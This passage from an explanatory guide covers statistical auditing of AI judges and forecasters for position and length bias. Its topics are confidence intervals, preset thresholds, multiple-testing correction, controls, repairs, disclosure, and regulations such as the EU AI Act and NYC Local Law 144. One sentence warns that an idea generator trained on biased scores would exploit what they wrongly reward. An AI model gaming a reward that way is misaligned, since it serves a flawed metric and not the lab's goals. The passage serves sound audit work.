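Auditors who don't know *ρ* can use a cluster bootstrap, as Zhang and Stadie did for their confidence intervals. In this example, they would draw 250 papers at random with replacement, keep every pair from each one, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. For event forecasters, each cluster should contain the questions that depend on the same event, such as an election.

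The margin also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the model more often on the same 1,000 pairs gives a very precise score for those pairs but can't remove the uncertainty about new ones. The lab cares about new ideas, so it needs the wider margin. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, some models differed significantly from each other on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

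### Thresholds set in advance

Statistical significance is a poor criterion for passing a model, because with enough data even a trivial bias is significant. In the rubric experiments by Xu and colleagues, an unbiased judge would choose the last score 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose it 21.1% of the time on the largest dataset, and the test for position bias was significant. Qwen3.5-27B chose it 21.7% of the time on a dataset one fifth the size, but the test was not significant. An auditor relying on significance alone would have flagged only GPT-OSS-120B, even though its deviation was smaller.

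A threshold should instead be the largest effect the user can tolerate. Suppose the lab decided beforehand that accuracy must be at least 65% and that order may affect at most 20% of pairs. The model meets the first condition, because the lower end of its accuracy interval, 67.9%, is above 65%. It fails the second, because order affects 30% of pairs, plus or minus about 4 points. If an interval had included its threshold, the result would have been inconclusive and the lab would have needed more pairs.

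Setting thresholds before testing prevents the lab from choosing ones that the model happens to pass. Article 9 of the EU AI Act similarly requires developers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 289 features at the usual 5% level should expect about 14 false alarms if the model uses none of them. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m* for *m* tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

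Soumik used this method on 20 comparisons of ways to improve a judge. The table applies it to the five smallest p-values.

| Judge and method | p-value | Threshold | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined method | < 0.0001 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined method | < 0.0001 | 0.0026 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 0.0009 | 0.0028 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both orders | 0.004 | 0.0029 | No |
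| Llama 3.3-70B, combined method | 0.011 | – | No |

The paper's abstract also reports three surviving results, while its results section reports two. The two results that did not survive may still be real. With 400 test cases, the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more, and these two were 4.7 and 4.5 points. An audit should report this minimum detectable effect next to any finding of "no significant difference", so that readers know how large a bias could have gone undetected.

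Wen and colleagues reported no such correction for the 289 features they tested on their research forecaster, but chance does not explain most of their results. With 1,585 independent pairs split evenly, a gap in accuracy would have to reach about 8 points to remain significant under the strictest correction, compared with 4 points for a single test. The average gap was 12.8 points. However, they paired ideas from the same paper, and if their pairs were as closely related as those in the worked audit, the 8-point threshold would rise to about 11 points.

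Strict corrections make small biases harder to find. An auditor with enough data can use half of the pairs to look for suspicious features, then test only the ten most suspicious on the other half. The correction then covers ten tests instead of 289.

### Checking that the audit works

A clean result means little if the audit would have missed the fault. To check whether the tests can detect a fault, an auditor can add a known one to a model, which is then called a positive control. In the planted-leakage experiment by Zhang and Stadie, the positive control was the model that saw the outcomes. The matching model that did not see them was a negative control, which shows what results a method gives when there is no fault to find.

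Training two models takes a lot of work, but an order test has a simpler control. The auditor can write a short script that returns the model's answers unchanged except in a random 10% of pairs, where it always returns whichever option is listed first. Suppose the model has no positional bias and changes its answer at random in another 10% of pairs. The added bias then produces an average *z* of about 7 with 1,000 pairs but only about 1.6 with 50, so a 50-pair audit would usually miss a bias of this size.

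The script can also pick the longer description in some pairs, to test the subset comparison for length. It can't reproduce a bias that a model learned in training and combines with information from the content. To create that kind of bias, the auditor has to add a shortcut to a copy of the training data and train a model on it.

Negative controls also take little work. The auditor can flip a coin for each paper and test whether the model is more accurate on the "heads" papers. This made-up feature should produce a false alarm 5% of the time. With the clustering in the worked audit, an analysis that treated pairs as independent would produce a false alarm about 16% of the time, showing that its margins of error were too narrow.

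### Retrain, average, restrict or reject

The model in the worked audit failed the lab's limit on order effects, but it may still be useful. The easiest repair is to run every comparison in both orders and accept only the answers that agree. The model would then decide 700 of 1,000 pairs and get 80% of those right. If the lab's researchers decide the other 300 and are right 60% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 71% to 74%. The 140 pairs the model gets wrong in both orders stay wrong, and its answers can't be used to distinguish them from the 560 it gets right.

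Retraining makes sense when the fault comes from data that the developer controls. Here the old records list the winner first in 70% of pairs. Including each training pair in both orders would remove that pattern, but it would not remove position bias from other sources.

If the model fails only on an identifiable kind of input, restricting its use is better. For example, a forecaster that beats a simple rule only on language-processing research could still be useful in that field. The lab should reject the model if it loses to a simple rule on the intended task, or if its errors would be harmful and nobody would notice them in time.

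Every repair needs a fresh audit, because each one changes something that the first audit measured:

- Retraining can replace one shortcut with another, such as order with length.
- Accepting only consistent answers leaves a taste for long descriptions untouched, so that taste would cause a larger share of the remaining errors.
- Restricting the model's use changes the mix of inputs, so the old accuracy and thresholds may no longer apply.

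The fresh audit should also use new pairs. If the lab tries ten repairs on the same 1,000 pairs and keeps the best, it will partly be selecting for luck. If the repaired models are all equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the best of the ten will look about 2.4 points better than it is, on average. In practice the exaggeration would be smaller, because the models share the same test pairs and their errors would partly overlap.

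The International Network calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of evaluation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the data for the final test. Testing on 250 of the lab's pairs instead of all 1,000 would double the margin of error on accuracy to about 6 points. A lab that plans to compare only two or three repairs could reasonably keep more data for the final test.

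### When a cheaper audit is enough

A full audit is hard to justify if mistakes do little harm. For example, if a lab will eventually run every idea and uses the model only to decide the order, a wrong answer only delays a good idea. The Federal Reserve accepts a much lighter approach for models that a bank considers immaterial. The bank may only need to identify them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. The International Network leaves open which checks an evaluator with few resources should do first.

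Reversing the order of the options in each pair is a strong candidate for an audit test, because it needs no correct answers. If the order changed the model's choice in 30% of pairs, a sample of 200 unlabelled pairs would estimate that share to within about 6 points, enough to reveal a serious problem. The test is also cheap. Soumik's best configuration, which judges each pair in both orders, cost about $1 per 1,000 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $15 with Claude Sonnet 4. Counting the obvious features in the training data as well would take an afternoon.

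The argument for a light audit no longer applies when the model's use changes. If the lab later uses the same scores to train a system that generates ideas, that system would learn to exploit whatever the scores wrongly reward. A small error can also matter if the model makes millions of decisions, or if several models share the same biased data. The lab should therefore write down which changes would trigger a full audit.

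### What to disclose

An audit report should let readers recalculate the main results. For an order test, it should include all four counts from the worked audit. Readers who see only the 71% can't tell how often order changed the answer. If they also have the 56%, they can work out that it did so in 30% of pairs, but not that these changes favored the first position four times as often as the second. If the model can answer "tie", the report should also give the number of ties.

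It should also include:

- the intended use, and uses that the audit didn't cover
- the source and dates of the test data, with the number of papers or events behind it
- every feature tested, including those with no significant effect, and when the auditor chose the features and thresholds
- margins of error, the unit used for clustering and the smallest effect the test could detect
- the results of any positive and negative controls
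- every repair that the developer tried, and whether the final test used new data
- the exact model version, provider, prompt and settings

The last item matters because, as the International Network points out, the same model's abilities can differ materially between providers. The Network also recommends keeping full logs, including those of any model judge, because summary scores are not enough to diagnose a problem later.

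Publishing every test pair would make the audit easier to check, but future models could then train on the answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the counts, the code and a sample of pairs, and give outside auditors access to the rest.

### What current rules and guidance require

None of the main rules and guidance documents explicitly requires an order-reversal test or a search for shortcuts. Some come closer than others, and only some are binding.

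Among binding laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring such an audit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently, and developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. An order test would be a sensible way to check consistency, but a developer could choose another. The article also requires systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, as happens when a ranker is trained on clicks on its own results.

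The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027.

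NIST's guidance is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests, with comments due by March 31, 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a broader draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. The comment period for that draft ended on October 6.

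The current US bank guidance replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026. It mentions testing on data from later periods, comparing predictions with real outcomes and setting performance thresholds, all of which could expose a shortcut. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI, so it covers a conventional model that predicts loan defaults but not a language model that grades loan applications. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative ones.

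New York City has enforced a bias-testing law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit compares how often the tool selects, or scores highly, people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a test of accuracy. A tool that simply favoured whichever application came first could have a ratio of 1, as long as the order of applications was unrelated to sex and race.
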